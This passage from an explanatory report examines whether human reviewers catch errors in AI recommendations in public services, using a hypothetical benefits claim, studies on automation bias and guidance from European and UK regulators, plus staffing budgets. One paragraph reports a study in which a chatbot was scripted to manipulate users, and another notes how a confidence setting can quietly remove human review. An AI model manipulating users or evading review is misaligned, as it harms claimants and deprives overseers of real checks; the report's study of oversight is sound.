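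The tool showed only a number, which may also have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had shown a summary of the data, workers might have trusted the summary and not opened the originals. Mrs Hale's reviewer received a summary of this kind.

### When the recommendation discriminates

Reviewers are supposed to catch unfair recommendations as well as inaccurate ones. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do in the recruitment and lending experiment mentioned earlier, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

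First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep money that somebody had lent them. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if a person they chose had added more sums or repaid more money.

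One group chose without AI. A second group received grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third received grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic model, the preference for women became discrimination against them and Italians were also disadvantaged, which neither the professionals nor the warning prevented.

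People rejected many of the AI's recommendations, but the recommendations still changed who lost out. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a system's advice even when it would help, and no automation bias, the tendency to follow such advice blindly.

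The experiment measured how often people agreed with the recommendations and what choices resulted, but not the share of wrong recommendations they rejected. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The results support this for reviewers with similar incentives. The professionals earned money for picking good performers and nothing for being fair. The generic models also predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91 to 92% compared with 84.5%), although the researchers had no separate data to test them on. A participant who wanted to earn more therefore had a reason to prefer the discriminatory advice. A public body could clearly require its reviewers to ignore nationality, and in follow-up interviews the professionals asked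 for more guidance on when to override recommendations.

Prejudice can also affect which recommendations people believe. Gaudeul and colleagues cite experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on what the latter call *selective adherence*. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, but participants were more inclined to adopt a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction made no significant difference to this tendency. Spatola reports that in his own experiments, advice from a human expert influenced people more than advice from an algorithm.

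These experiments measured agreement, but selective adherence would also affect detection. If the council's wrong recommendations were split equally between two groups of claimants, its detection rate of 40% could be an average of 60% for one group and 20% for the other. More reassuringly, the Joint Research Centre found that people's own preferences influenced their choices, but no more strongly with AI than without it.

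### Agreement is not the same as deference

The easiest figure for a public body to produce about its reviewers is the share of recommendations they accept. A high share doesn't prove that reviewers defer to the system, though critics often treat it as proof. A reviewer *agrees* with a recommendation when the decision matches it, and *defers* when they accept it because the system made it. Two people who are good at the same job will agree most of the time without either deferring to the other.

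Suppose an official never sees the system's recommendations and decides every case from the file. Let *a* be the system's accuracy and *b* the official's. If there are two possible outcomes and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If an official and an AI system judge the same yes-or-no cases independently and each is right 95% of the time, they agree in 90.5% of cases. If each is right 99% of the time, they agree in 98%. An auditor who saw the 98% figure might well suspect the official of rubber-stamping the AI's recommendations, even though the official never saw them.

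Figures from before a system arrived can help separate deference from independent agreement. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated which earlier cases would have received the mandatory label if the tool had existed. Workers had screened in 58% of them. After the tool arrived, they screened in 71% of such cases. The later figure alone would overstate the tool's influence, because workers would probably have screened in most of these cases anyway. Assuming nothing else changed, the tool accounts for about 13 percentage points. This increase is not necessarily deference, since a high score may have prompted some workers to open a record they would otherwise have skipped.

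In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which rated suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers used the rating when deciding whether to charge a suspect or offer a place on a rehabilitation programme. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says officers frequently followed the rating and calls this a classic case of automation bias. That may be right, but officers and the tool would also have agreed often if both gave weight to a suspect's criminal record. Establishing deference would require knowing what officers decided about similar suspects when they had no rating, or a different one.

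The EDPS says that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, an institution should presume that the process is automated and protect people accordingly. This is a sensible precaution because the institution often cannot tell from its own records why staff agreed with the recommendations. It could still be unfair to treat a high acceptance rate as evidence of misconduct by a particular official.

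A low acceptance rate also doesn't prove that reviewers are judging independently. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people went against the AI's grades almost as often as they followed them, but the generic model still turned a preference for women into discrimination against women.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

Public bodies may care more about whether decisions improve than about who caught which error. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments compared people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. To compare results across tasks, the researchers divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much performance varies.

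People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. In decision tasks, where people chose between fixed options, that loss was 0.27. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination improved on people alone by 0.46, but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

One of the papers they analysed shows the difference well because it used the same interface and level of AI accuracy for different tasks.

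| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The bird figures fit this. The AI alone got 27 of every 100 images wrong, and people working with the AI got 10 wrong. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, a detection rate of at least 63%.

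The hotel figures don't allow a similar conclusion. People using the AI made four more errors per 100 reviews than the AI alone. They might have caught none of its 27 errors and rejected about 5% of its correct answers, or caught half of its errors and rejected about 24% of its correct answers. Final accuracy would be 69% in both cases, so an institution that measures only final accuracy could not tell whether its reviewers need to be more sceptical or less.

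Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. The findings were similar. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results because the other experiments did not test the AI alone. The loss is slightly larger than in 2024, but this doesn't show that human-AI combinations are getting worse, because the margins of error overlap and the studies are almost entirely different.

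AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages and describe this as a sanity check. The results combine gains in accuracy, speed and creative quality. An experiment in which people write faster with a chatbot therefore counts towards the average, though it provides little evidence about whether an official would notice a missing letter.

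Both analyses also set a demanding standard, because they compare people and AI together with whichever did better alone in that experiment. Picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate how good that option is. A council choosing between staff, a system and both usually has to decide before it knows which would do best.

The most encouraging result comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which studied real decisions in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decided which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, chance determined whether a team could see a family's risk score. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. It was based mainly on the family's history with child protection services and did not use the new allegation. Teams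 did not have to consult the score, but did in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Among the 4,681 children in the study, those whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others. They also did better by 0.05 standard deviations on an index of six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. Teams that could see the score investigated more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those who were healthier, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their written notes suggest that, because the score summarised the family's history, they were freer to consider what had changed in the family and what the caller was now alleging.

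Grimon and Mills did not measure how often teams caught wrong scores, because nobody established which scores were wrong. They also could not test the algorithm on its own, for legal and practical reasons. They estimate from the data that teams with the score would probably have done better than the score alone, but this is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. The result for the index only just reaches statistical significance (*p* = 0.046). The study is also part of a research programme co-led by the developer of the tool, although the researchers registered the trial in advance and used hospital records that the developers did not have.

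The Colorado result is compatible with the average losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Those losses came from tasks in which the AI performed better than people, but the Colorado teams could use what the caller had said, which the algorithm did not have.

### Which findings apply to a benefits office?

Green (2022) concludes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies expect of them. Results from Allegheny and Colorado show that this is not true everywhere, but staff there worked in conditions that many offices do not provide.

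| Study | Reviewers | What it measured | Main difference from Mrs Hale's reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram experiment, described by the EDPS | 27 radiologists | Accuracy when the advice was wrong | They saw the whole image, and nothing had been left out |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child welfare call workers | Decisions when the score was wrong | They had the call, the correct records and time to read them |
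| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals | Agreement and discrimination | They owed applicants no public duty and earned money for picking good performers |
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of social workers | Children's later hospital visits | About five people discussed each case and had to agree |

The recommendations in the last three studies were scores or grades. Staff who receive a score still have to read the file to learn about the family, whereas a generated summary can replace the file. The favourable evidence therefore applies best to officials who receive a score and work from the original documents, and least to those who, like Mrs Hale's reviewer, read a summary instead.

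The type of question also matters. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as identifying a disease, where there is an answer to find, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. The experiments described here fit that division, since the radiologists leaned towards wrong suggestions and the recruiters and lenders resisted useful ones. If the pattern holds in public offices, officials may accept too many wrong findings about a claimant's income and reject too many correct predictions about who will struggle to find work. Training that only warned staff against trusting AI could then lead them to reject even more correct predictions.

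Experiments may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because errors are common and the work is brief. In the Australian experiment, 30% of answers were wrong, while the council's reviewers see wrong recommendations 5% of the time and use the system every day for months. Spatola argues that people become less able to detect errors as they adapt to highly automated work, especially when questioning the system doesn't seem worth the effort. On the other hand, officials know their rules better than most experimental participants and may have to answer for their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias, but also research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on the system. A benefits office may combine accountability, time pressure and complex tasks, so it is unclear whether its reviewers would catch a larger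 or smaller share of errors than participants in experiments.

The Allegheny result may also weaken with time. The workers in that study had learned to assess families without a score, and the data end in December 2017, 17 months after the tool came into use. As experienced staff leave, more of the people checking the tool will never have done the job without it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who join later will do as well.

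## How can a public body organise review so that errors are found?

The call workers in Allegheny County had heard the allegation and could open the family's records, so they did not have to depend on the score. A benefits office can put its reviewers in a similar position by changing what they see and when they see it. Suppose Mrs Hale's council replaces its single approval screen with seven steps.

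| Step | What happens to Mrs Hale's claim | Error the step targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the cases | The claim goes to a reviewer because the system recommends refusal | Wrong recommendations that nobody looks at |
| 2. Show the file | The reviewer sees her payslips, statements and letter, but no summary, score or draft | Omissions in the summary |
| 3. Record a provisional judgement | He enters £1,350 and "qualifies", and names the documents he used | Approval without a view of his own |
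| 4. Reveal the recommendation | The system's £1,750 appears beside his £1,350 | The reviewer's own slips |
| 5. Resolve the disagreement | A second official decides from the file, without seeing either figure | Mistaken rejections, and giving in to the system |
| 6. Log the reasons | "The summary left out the employer's letter" | The same fault in other claims |
| 7. Audit a sample | A separate team decides some files again, including files that nobody reviewed | Errors that the system and the reviewer share |

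The evidence concerns individual steps, and some have much more of it than others.

### Choosing which cases to review

If the council can't fully review every claim, it could base the level of review on the consequences for the claimant. A reviewer would fully check every recommended refusal or reduction, along with any file containing a document that the system did not use. Mrs Hale's claim would qualify on both grounds. Recommendations to grant could get a lighter check, but a grant that no official considers may be a solely automated decision and need the legal safeguards that apply to such decisions.

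Reviewers have less work if they see only the outputs for which the system reports low confidence, but they then miss errors in high-confidence outputs. The council's system had read £1,750 correctly from a genuine payslip, so it might well have reported high confidence in Mrs Hale's income. Suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations in the council's 1,000 have low confidence scores and 20 have high ones. Reviewers who see only the low-confidence cases could catch all 30 and report a perfect detection rate, but the other 20 claimants would still receive wrong, unchecked decisions.

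The rule's effect also depends on technical settings that a manager may never see. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, an older language model, to sort 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. The study tested eight configurations, which differed in matters such as the instructions and the output format. All eight matched human coders about equally often (68.2 to 70.3%). But a rule that sent every output with a score below 0.99 to a human reviewer would have flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs, depending on the configuration.

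In the default configuration, the rule flagged 36% of outputs. The unflagged labels matched the human coding 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all labels, so the score was informative. These figures imply that about a third of the labels that differed from the human coding would have escaped review. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged almost nothing, and the unflagged labels were hardly more accurate than the full set. This may be partly an artefact, because Yorke's procedure could read the score before the final answer, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. It does show that a supplier could remove most of the review by changing one setting, without anyone changing the written rule.

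Running the system several times and reviewing only the cases where the runs disagree has a similar weakness. For 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. Some of those may be human mistakes, or questions that fit two topics, but a reviewer who saw only disagreements between runs would never look at them.

The council therefore also needs a random sample of all claims, including those about which the system is confident. If auditors decide 300 randomly chosen high-confidence claims again and find no errors, the council can be about 95% sure that the error rate for such claims is below 1%. (If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 claims would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) In its 2025 analysis, the EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's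 confidence is low. It also points out that sampling usually finds a mistake after it has taken effect, and that people outside the sample may get no remedy. If the sample shows that the council has wrongly refused some tenants, the council therefore still has to find the others affected.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking a reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the recommendation is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision so that people think the case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

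In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 members of the public, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Each of the others used one of the forcing designs, in which they either decided first and could then update their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

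When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion straight away picked the correct ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people in the forcing designs and 49% for people without any AI. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay.

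Across all the questions, the forcing designs did about as well as immediate explanations (57% against 56%). This suggests that people who resisted more of the wrong suggestions also used slightly fewer of the correct ones. In a benefits office, where perhaps 5% of recommendations are wrong rather than 25%, that loss could outweigh the gain unless someone checks the rejections.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A council that judged its new procedure by a staff survey might therefore drop the part that reduced overreliance. In the same study, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average.

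Newer evidence is less favourable. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to manipulate them. Participants without help followed 71.7% of the recommendations it steered them towards. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%, but a warning that also required a written reply had no detectable benefit. Each group had only 30 people, and they were responding to a warning, not deciding a case before seeing any advice. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that requiring a written reply will make reviewers think.

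Teaching people about their own biases has also had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who received training made fewer diagnostic errors, and a study in which training medical students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

Part of the case for showing the file first is independent of these experiments. Forcing makes people think harder about information they already have, but Mrs Hale's reviewer didn't have the decisive letter. Opening the file would have given it to him, whatever he thought of the AI.

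The reviewer's form should offer three answers: "qualifies", "does not qualify" and "cannot decide yet". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who were not paid for accuracy suspended judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice only to 7%. A reviewer who needs another payslip is more likely to ask for it if he can say so before he sees a confident answer from the AI.

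How the recommendation then appears may also matter. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports a 2022 experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African American and Muslim men. When the system gave descriptive flags instead, their decisions remained unbiased. By analogy, the council's screen could show "£1,750, from March payslip" beside the reviewer's figure, without the word "refuse" or a letter ready to sign.

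These measures fail if the reviewer still has only four minutes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which discusses the review of AI-written software, warns that combining a forcing step with an impossible deadline may leave less time to reflect on the most serious cases. A hurried reviewer would probably learn to type any plausible figure to reach the next screen.

### When the reviewer and the system disagree

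The comparison sometimes reveals a simple mistake, such as a forgotten payslip, and the reviewer can correct his figure. But the experiments on written explanations showed that people who have formed their own view still often abandon it for a wrong AI answer. The council could therefore let him change his provisional judgement only if he names the document or rule that changed his mind, and not accept the system's figure of £1,750 as a reason.

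If he and the system still disagree, a second official should decide. The EDPS distinguishes two versions of this *four-eyes principle*. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, each judges the case without knowing the other's view. Mrs Hale's original claim had a sequential review, which repeated the first mistake. A parallel review takes more work, because the second official has to start from the file, but it gives the council a separate judgement.

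Suppose a system makes wrong recommendations in 100 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers reject 60 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 correct ones. If their rejections stand, 85 decisions are wrong. Now suppose a second official decides the 105 disputed cases from the file and is right 95% of the time, whether the system or the reviewer was wrong. That official wrongly overturns about three of the 60 correct rejections but reverses about 43 of the 45 mistaken ones, so wrong decisions fall to about 45. In 40 of these, the first reviewer accepted a wrong recommendation, so the second official never saw the case.

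If every rejection leads to a second review and no acceptance does, rejecting becomes the harder choice again. The council can reduce this problem by also sending a random share of accepted cases to the second official, and by not counting the time spent waiting for a second review against the first reviewer. The second official should not know whether the first reviewer accepted or rejected the recommendation.

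### Logging the reasons and auditing a sample

For each claim, the log should contain the provisional judgement, the recommendation, the final decision and the document the decision was based on. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, says that organisations should log overrides and the reasons for them. If the log also contains the provisional judgement, the council can see how often reviewers gave up their view after seeing the AI's, and in which direction. If ten reviewers had written £1,350 and then approved refusals at £1,750, a count of overrides would not include any of those changes.

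Somebody also has to read the log for patterns, such as several missing letters in a week, that call for reopening earlier claims.

A team that did not handle the claims then audits a random sample to find errors that the procedure missed. The team decides each claim again from the original documents before looking at the first outcome. This can find cases that the reviewer and the system both got wrong, which leave no useful log entry because the two agreed. The auditors also need the legislation, in case the council's manual misstates the arrears rule. The ICO expects an organisation to write down its sampling method, sample size and tolerance for error. It also expects a way to review decisions again if one reviewer has made serious mistakes, and warns that reviewers' mistakes can corrupt the AI system's later decisions, as could have happened in the Dutch benefits service.

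### The EDPS analysis and checklist

The EDPS analysis, published in September 2025, argues that organisations are too optimistic about human oversight. They assume, for instance, that a system will hand over unusual cases by itself, or that a person can make up for a poor system. The analysis adopts four conditions from earlier research: reviewers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting a fair decision more than a fast one.

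In May 2026 the supervisor turned much of this into a list of boxes to tick. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* is for EU institutions, but a council could borrow it. Among other things, it asks whether:

- reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they review;
- more than one person independently checks decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights;
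- there is a documented way to break ties and to take disagreements to senior management;
- reviewers can "stop the line", which means pausing the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal;
- the institution periodically tests reviewers' decisions without the system's help;
- it regularly inserts anomalies to see whether reviewers notice them;
- it audits a set share of decision logs, such as 10%, with both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

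The unaided tests address a loss of skill that the other items could miss. An official who has approved summaries for two years may no longer be able to work out a claim from payslips, and nobody will notice while the summaries are right. The power to stop the line goes further than the power to refer a pattern, because the reviewer can use it before anyone else agrees. To keep claims moving during a pause, the ICO suggests falling back on manual or partly manual processing, with an agreed limit on how long it can be used.

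The checklist is a self-assessment tool and, according to its disclaimer, "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool". Ticking every box would not prove that a public body had complied with the AI Act or data protection law, or that its reviewers find errors. One item covers whether a maximum workload exists, but the checklist doesn't set the maximum, so a council that allowed 105 claims a day could tick that box. Some items do cover results, including how quickly and accurately reviewers respond to inserted anomalies.

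The EDPS also says that an institution should not put into production a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. So if Mrs Hale's council found that one summary in five left out a document, it should fix or withdraw the summaries before hiring more people to catch the omissions.

### Why the override rate is a poor measure

The checklist gives override frequency and error detection rate as examples of performance indicators. Override frequency is much easier to collect, but it is also much easier to misread. For example, the EDPS describes an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, but a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether officers judged for themselves.

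The reviewers in the earlier example catch 60% of wrong recommendations and reject 5% of correct ones. Because the system is wrong 10% of the time, they override 10.5% of its recommendations (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05). A colleague who rejected 10.5% of recommendations at random, without opening a file, would have the same override rate.

| In 1,000 cases | Reviewers who check | Colleague who rejects at random |
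|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 100) | 60 | 10.5 |
| Correct recommendations rejected (of 900) | 45 | 94.5 |
| Override rate | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Final decisions that are wrong | 8.5% | 18.4% |

The colleague has the same override rate but leaves more than twice as many wrong decisions, and does far worse than the system would have done alone. A manager who set a 10% override target to encourage independence could end up with more reviewers who perform this badly.

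*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment on ways to present AI advice, uses two measures that separate skill from willingness to reject. They come from signal detection theory, which studies how people tell a signal from noise. Let *H* be the detection rate and *F* the false rejection rate, and let *Z* convert a percentage into its position on a standard bell curve, so that *Z*(50%) is zero:

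sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well a reviewer tells wrong recommendations from correct ones. A higher criterion means the reviewer is more reluctant to reject. The reviewers who check have a sensitivity of about 1.9 and a criterion of about 0.7. The colleague has a sensitivity of zero because he rejects wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate.

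Training that warns staff about AI errors can help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that warnings reduced how much people took on an AI's biases in a medical task. But a warning might only make reviewers more suspicious of all recommendations, without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If their detection rate rose from 60% to 75% while their sensitivity stayed the same, their false rejection rate would rise from 5% to about 11%. With a system that is wrong 10% of the time, over 12% of final decisions would then be wrong, compared with 10% without review. The detection rate alone would not show this increase in errors, so a training provider that reported only that figure could present the training as a success.

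### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

The council can tell the careful reviewers from their colleague more quickly with seeded errors, which it makes itself, than by waiting for auditors to find natural ones. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, auditors would have to make fresh decisions on about 1,840 claims to find 92 natural errors.

The number it needs depends on the precision it wants. For a detection rate *d* and a margin of error *m*, at 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

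*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *m*²

The council needs about 92 seeded errors to estimate a detection rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points. With only 20, the margin would be about 21 points. Twenty would still usually expose the colleague who rejects at random, since he would catch about two and a careful reviewer would catch about 12. These figures assume that the errors are unrelated trials. If the errors are near copies of one another, or if reviewers differ a lot, the council needs more. It also needs about 92 errors for each rate it reports separately, such as the detection rates for wrong refusals and wrong grants.

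No real claimant's outcome should depend on a reviewer's decision about a test claim. The council could invent applicants or use closed files with identifying details removed. The software must stop the decision on a test claim from producing a letter, a payment, a fraud referral or training data for the system. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which claims are tests, and the council should allow time for the tests so that real applicants don't wait longer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepts inserted anomalies only where they neither harm individuals nor impair reviewers' performance.

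Public bodies could test reviewers the way airports test baggage screeners. According to the EDPS, Threat Image Projection inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. This helps because people supervising a system are known to become less vigilant when failures are rare. Testing reviewers during ordinary work is also more realistic than giving them a special exam. If a third of the summaries in an exam were wrong, the council's reviewers would probably search harder than usual, whereas 92 invented claims spread over several months of ordinary work would barely change how often they meet an error.

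The council also needs the false rejection rate, which auditors can estimate by deciding a sample of real rejections and acceptances again.

A harder test checks whether reviewers stick to a correct judgement. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation provides deliberately misleading information when a reviewer disagrees with the AI. For example, after a reviewer enters the right income for an invented claimant, the screen could show a persuasive but false reason for the system's figure. The claimant is invented because the same false reason could cause a wrongful refusal on a real claim.

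A test can also overstate reviewers' performance if its seeded errors are easier to spot than the system's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on software security, proposes a ratio that would reveal this. Adapted to review, it is the share of the system's own errors that reviewers miss, divided by the share of independently seeded errors they miss. If reviewers miss 40% of seeded errors but an audit finds they missed 70% of the system's, the ratio is 1.75, and the council should not report 60% as its real detection rate. It could then add the missed errors to the next test. Ghanem also advises keeping test sets confidential and rotating them. Otherwise, reviewers may learn to recognise the invented claimants.

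### Checking that review exists and testing that it works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of examining human oversight. An auditor with a checklist asks whether the reviewer is trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An empirical test has reviewers work with the system for a set time and measures whether they detect its errors and correctly override them. Checklists cost little, but an office can pass one without finding any errors. Tests provide direct evidence, but they need people who can design and interpret them, and the results may not apply to another office or a new version of the system.

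Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing where a checklist gives no clear result. This seems too lenient for a benefits office, because the clearest checklist results can be the most misleading. Mrs Hale's council might have passed every item. A failed item is more informative than a passed one. If reviewers cannot open the file, they will miss omissions, and a test with 92 seeded errors is not needed to show this. The council could therefore use the checklist first to find obvious defects, then test the arrangements that pass, and test again when the software, the screen or the workload changes.

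Official documents often leave this second part open. Yorke examined 37 from the UK and the EU and found that both sets call for testing and human oversight but leave important choices of measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies. One British testing framework does suggest, as an example, that reviewers should judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That works only if the reviewers can recognise an unacceptable output, and the two officials who approved Mrs Hale's refusal would have judged it acceptable.

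## How much staff time and expertise does review need?

The checks that would have found Mrs Hale's letter all take time, because staff have to read the file, settle disagreements and audit a sample. The council bought its system to save staff time, so its finance director will want to know how much of the saving would be left after these checks.

### A budget for 100,000 recommendations

Suppose, with invented figures, that the system makes 100,000 recommendations a year, 20,000 to refuse or reduce a benefit and 80,000 to grant one. A full-time reviewer has 1,400 working hours a year after leave, sickness and meetings.

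Reviewing every recommendation for 20 minutes would take 33,333 hours, or about 24 full-time staff. At three minutes each, slightly less than Mrs Hale's reviewer had, it would take 5,000 hours, or fewer than four staff. The council could instead check only the adverse recommendations and a random 5% of the rest. Those 24,000 checks would take 8,000 hours at 20 minutes each, or about six staff.

These figures cover only the first check. For the full cost, assume that:

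- before the council had the system, an official took 30 minutes to decide a claim;
- reviewers who check fully disagree with the system in 10% of cases, and a second official then spends as long on the file as the first;
- 1,000 people appeal each year, and each appeal takes two hours of staff time;
- audits take 1,000 hours, and training adds 5% to the total.

| Hours a year | No system | Full check of everything | Full check of refusals and 5% of grants | Three-minute approval |
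|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision or check | 50,000 | 33,333 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Second review | 0 | 3,333 | 800 | 0 |
| Appeals | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Audit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Training | 2,650 | 1,983 | 590 | 400 |
| Total | 55,650 | 41,650 | 12,390 | 8,400 |
| Full-time staff | 39.8 | 29.8 | 8.9 | 6.0 |

A supplier's business case would probably use the last column, which saves about 34 posts. Fully checking every case saves only ten. If each post costs £50,000 a year, that is a saving of £500,000 a year before the council pays for the software. There would be no saving if a full check took a little over 27 minutes instead of 20. That could easily happen, because a reviewer who works from the original documents does most of what an official did before.

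The selective plan in the third column needs about three more people than three-minute approval but still keeps over 90% of its saving. It would also have given Mrs Hale's reviewer time to read the employer's letter.

Checking only a 5% sample of grants leaves most of the wrongly favourable results unexamined. If 3% of the 80,000 grants are wrong, the sample contains about 120 of them and misses the other 2,280. If each missed error costs the council £500, it loses £1.14 million a year. Checking the remaining 76,000 grants would take 18 more reviewers for the first check alone, at a cost of about £900,000. If they caught 60% of the errors, they would prevent about £680,000 of losses, and if they rejected 5% of correct grants, they would also dispute about 3,700 valid claims. On these figures, the extra checks would cost more than they save. They would be worthwhile if the average error were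 £2,000, and the council could reasonably check the largest grants first.

The table also assumes that the number of appeals stays the same, which favours three-minute approval. If hasty checks led to 3,000 more appeals, the council would need over four more staff to handle them, and the selective plan would be cheaper. But many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, so the council keeps its saving and they don't get the money.

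### What regulators and councils have counted

Published estimates are of little use for such a budget. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, estimates that its new guidance will cost each organisation £111, but this covers only one manager's time to read it, at £35 an hour. Reading the 14,184 words at 75 words a minute takes three hours and ten minutes, in which a reviewer could fully check nine claims. The ICO calls the estimate a lower bound because several teams in a large organisation would need to read the guidance.

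The assessment lists other costs, such as new procedures, fairness testing and record keeping, but does not estimate them, because the ICO is assessing its guidance and attributes most of these costs to the legislation. It also gives no figure for reviewers' time. At £35 an hour, which the ICO based on managers' pay, the 8,000 hours of first checks in the selective plan would cost £280,000 a year, though caseworkers probably earn less.

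The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that the algorithmic systems it uses to detect fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, according to the ICO. The ICO does not report how much staff checking the estimate allows for.

Councils report shortages of staff and skills. In an opinion piece, Bossola, the chief technology officer of a software security company, cites a 2025 survey by the Local Government Association, which represents councils. Of the respondents, 56% named staff capability as a barrier to adopting AI and 52% named staff capacity. Only a third of councils responded, so the true figures could be quite different. The question also concerned adoption in general, and a council might have enough staff to install a system but too few to check its recommendations.

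The ICO cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Such surveys don't establish how much checking happens, since Mrs Hale's council could truthfully have said that it checked every output.

### Robodebt and the savings from removing officers

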